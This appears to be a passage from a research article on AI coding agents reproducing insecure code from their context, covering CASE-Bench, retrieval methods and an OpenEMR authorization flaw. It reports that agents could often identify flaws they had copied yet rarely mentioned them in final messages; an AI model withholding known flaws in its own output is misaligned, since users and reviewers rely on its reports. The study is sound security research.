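A second experiment used real functional tests. Agents wrote 96 web applications, either alone or in a folder next to finished applications that they didn't need for the task. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the secure pass rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with working alone, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The declines for individual agents were only 2.1 to 4.5 points, or roughly 6 to 13 programs out of 288, so the evidence of harm is weaker than in the C and C++ projects.

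The effect mostly disappeared when the flaws in the neighbouring code were of types that couldn't occur in the new application. This suggests that models reuse particular insecure patterns from the surrounding code where they fit, rather than writing less secure code in general. Pearce and colleagues had found a hint of this in 2021, in their test with database credentials.

In the C and C++ projects, asking agents to follow the existing code style widened the gap between the secure and insecure versions to 39–55 points. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general security reminder, narrowed it to 11–32 points. With the reminder, all of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs were secure when the project was secure, but only 68% were when it was insecure. On the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure surrounding code, so it seems to have made agents rely less on existing code, whether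 secure or not.

Programmers don't always choose which code a model imitates, because some editors automatically add recently viewed files and recent edits to the prompt. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tab, Tab, Bug* that insecure patterns can spread to new suggestions this way.

Agents could often identify the flaws they had copied when asked, but rarely mentioned them otherwise. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable programs by three of the agents and asked each agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. The agents identified the flaw 64% to 76% of the time. Across all five agents, warnings appeared in at most 12% of the final messages about vulnerable programs, and three agents never gave one.

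The researchers asked this question only about vulnerable programs, so the answers don't show how often an agent would report a flaw in secure code. When asked to explain their choices, agents said in about three-quarters of cases that they had followed similar code. A model's explanation of its own output isn't reliable evidence of the cause, but the comparison between the two versions of each project supports this one.

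### Seeing a safeguard without using it properly

Even with the hand-annotated code, only a quarter of the programs in CASE-Bench both worked and were secure. Yu and colleagues classified the exploitable programs by cause. With general-purpose retrieval, 20.6% of all programs were exploitable and had no adequate safeguard in the context, compared with 12.3% with the two security-focused methods. But the share that were exploitable because the model ignored or misapplied a safeguard in the context was higher with the security-focused methods, at 21.3% rather than 10.7%.

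Part of that rise is inevitable, because a model can't ignore a safeguard that it never received. The labels also come from imperfect automatic rules, but they still show that finding the right code solves only part of the problem.

A flaw in OpenEMR, open-source software for medical records, illustrates both parts. GCVE's *CVE-2022-2732* (2022) records it as missing authorization in versions before 7.0.0.1. Any logged-in user could send a request that amended a patient's record, even without permission.

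The model had to write the part of the page that handles these requests. The rest of the file checks a different permission, and only to decide how to display the form. The pages that list and print amendments have no check. The correct permission appears in another file, `demographics.php`, where it controls part of the patient's summary page.

Each condition produced 18 programs, three from each of the six models:

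| Context | Secure programs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target file alone | 0 | The file shows only the wrong permission |
| General-purpose retrieval | At most 3 | Searches favoured the unchecked pages |
| CodeGuarder | 1 | Code checked only for a login, or demanded administrator rights |
| Data-flow slice | 6 | – |
| Hand-annotated code | 12 | Four programs checked the permission too late |

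CodeGuarder's general advice couldn't include the name of the right permission. A login check doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker has an account, and requiring administrator rights locks out the doctors who need the page. The slice covered the request's path from the form to the database and included the check in `demographics.php`.

The four late checks are easy to miss when reading the code. In simplified form, the secure and exploitable versions contain the same two steps:

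```
secure:
    if the user lacks the amendment permission: stop
    if the user has submitted the form: save the amendment

exploitable:
    if the user has submitted the form: save the amendment
    if the user lacks the amendment permission: stop
```

The exploitable version saves the amendment before it rejects the user. The corrected page, Bandaru and Miller's *Add/Edit Amendments*, checks the permission first.

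Yu and colleagues chose this case because it showed the largest difference between conditions of any access-control task, so it isn't typical. With 18 programs per condition, the difference between three and six secure programs could be due to chance, but the difference between none and 12 could not.

### What do coding agents look at?

An agent can search for the safeguard on its own. Yu and colleagues ran three combinations of agent and model on every task three times, for a total of 1,305 runs. The agents could read and run the whole project but could write only the missing code. The table compares each combination with the best general-purpose retrieval method for the same model.

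| Method | Model | Project code seen (tokens) | Runs or contexts with the safeguard | Functional | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 141,000 | 29% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 204,000 | 36% | 74.0% | 18.4% |
| Code selected by Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7,200 | 22% | 66.9% | 17.9% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5.4 | 127,000 | 27% | 71.0% | 16.1% |
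| Retrieved similar code | GPT-5.4 | 7,800 | 19% | 68.3% | 17.0% |

The agents saw 16 to 26 times as much project code as an 8,000-token context can hold, but missed the relevant safeguard in about two-thirds of runs. They wrote more working code than the retrieval methods, but hardly any more code that was secure. Each task cost $0.91 to $1.41 with agents, compared with $0.05 to $0.09 with retrieval.

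Their searches help explain why. The agents named something functional, such as a file format, in about 71% of their queries, and a security concept in only 9%. Including queries with a security purpose but no security term raises the second share to 13%. The prompt didn't mention security, so the agents had no particular reason to look for a permission rule that their code would work without.

When an agent had seen and used the safeguard, its code was secure 34.5% of the time, compared with 12.7% when it hadn't seen it. But agents didn't use the safeguard in 41% of the runs where they saw it, and the secure pass rate in those runs was 15.8%. Combining these figures gives an estimate that agents both saw and used the safeguard in about 18% of all runs.

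These comparisons don't prove that seeing the safeguard made the code secure. Safeguards may be easier to find in tasks that are easier to complete securely, and an agent may be more likely to search for one if it already intends to add a check. The agent had seen the safeguard before its first edit in 81% of the relevant runs, so most agents didn't first come across it after writing the code. The stronger evidence is that adding and removing safeguards changed the results when everything else stayed the same.

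Agents also saw insecure exemplars more often than safeguards. In 43% to 51% of runs on the 74 tasks with such exemplars, they saw one. Their code was correct but exploitable in 62% of the runs where they saw one and 48% of the runs where they didn't.

Agents find much more of the relevant code when security is the task. *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 111 code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities and asked for a security report on each. The models opened 73% to 92% of the code an annotator had marked as relevant. Starting from the flawed change makes the search much easier than in CASE-Bench, but the result suggests that limited search ability isn't the only reason coding agents miss safeguards.

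The models cited only 9% to 36% of the relevant code in their reports. They may not have recognised its importance, as with the unused safeguards, but a report can also reach the right conclusion without citing every relevant function. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited only 14% of the relevant code and still correctly classified 75% of the changes as vulnerable.

### How far do the CASE-Bench results apply?

Yu and colleagues estimated that the main comparisons in CASE-Bench had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.6 points, and smaller differences are harder to detect. General-purpose retrieval could therefore help even though it showed no significant gain. Claude Code's selection, which gained 3.7 points, may well help a little. The single edits were exploratory, so the exact order of the four types of safeguard is also uncertain.

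Six of the 51 projects supplied 67 of the tasks, so a method that suits one of those projects could gain an advantage across many tasks. The slice's gain fell from 5.5 points to 4.9 when the researchers gave every project equal weight, and to 5.2 when they left out those six. The main pattern therefore doesn't depend on the six projects, but the sample is still limited to projects that had a reproducible exploit and a version the researchers could build.

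The models could edit only one region, whereas a programmer might put the check in a caller or correct a shared function. In 51 tasks, the original fix also changed other files, which remained vulnerable in the experiment. A secure solution was still possible within the region, but the model sometimes had to guard against values from code it couldn't change. Among the exploitable programs for those tasks, 14% contained a local check but still used an unchecked value from similar, unfixed code. The effect of context could be larger or smaller when a model builds a whole feature and chooses where to put its checks.

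The retrieval methods are also reconstructions in a common system rather than the original tools. Their ranking depends on how the code is judged, since static analysis would have ranked ProCC-Multi and CodeGuarder above the slice.

Models have improved since GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 12.6% secure pass rate is probably too low for current models. Sun and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, still imitate insecure code. Their results don't show whether those models are better at finding a safeguard in a large project, because the similar code was always close in purpose and wording to the code being written. A newer model may already write generic checks unprompted, so it could gain less from seeing one but still need to find a project-specific rule like OpenEMR's amendment permission.
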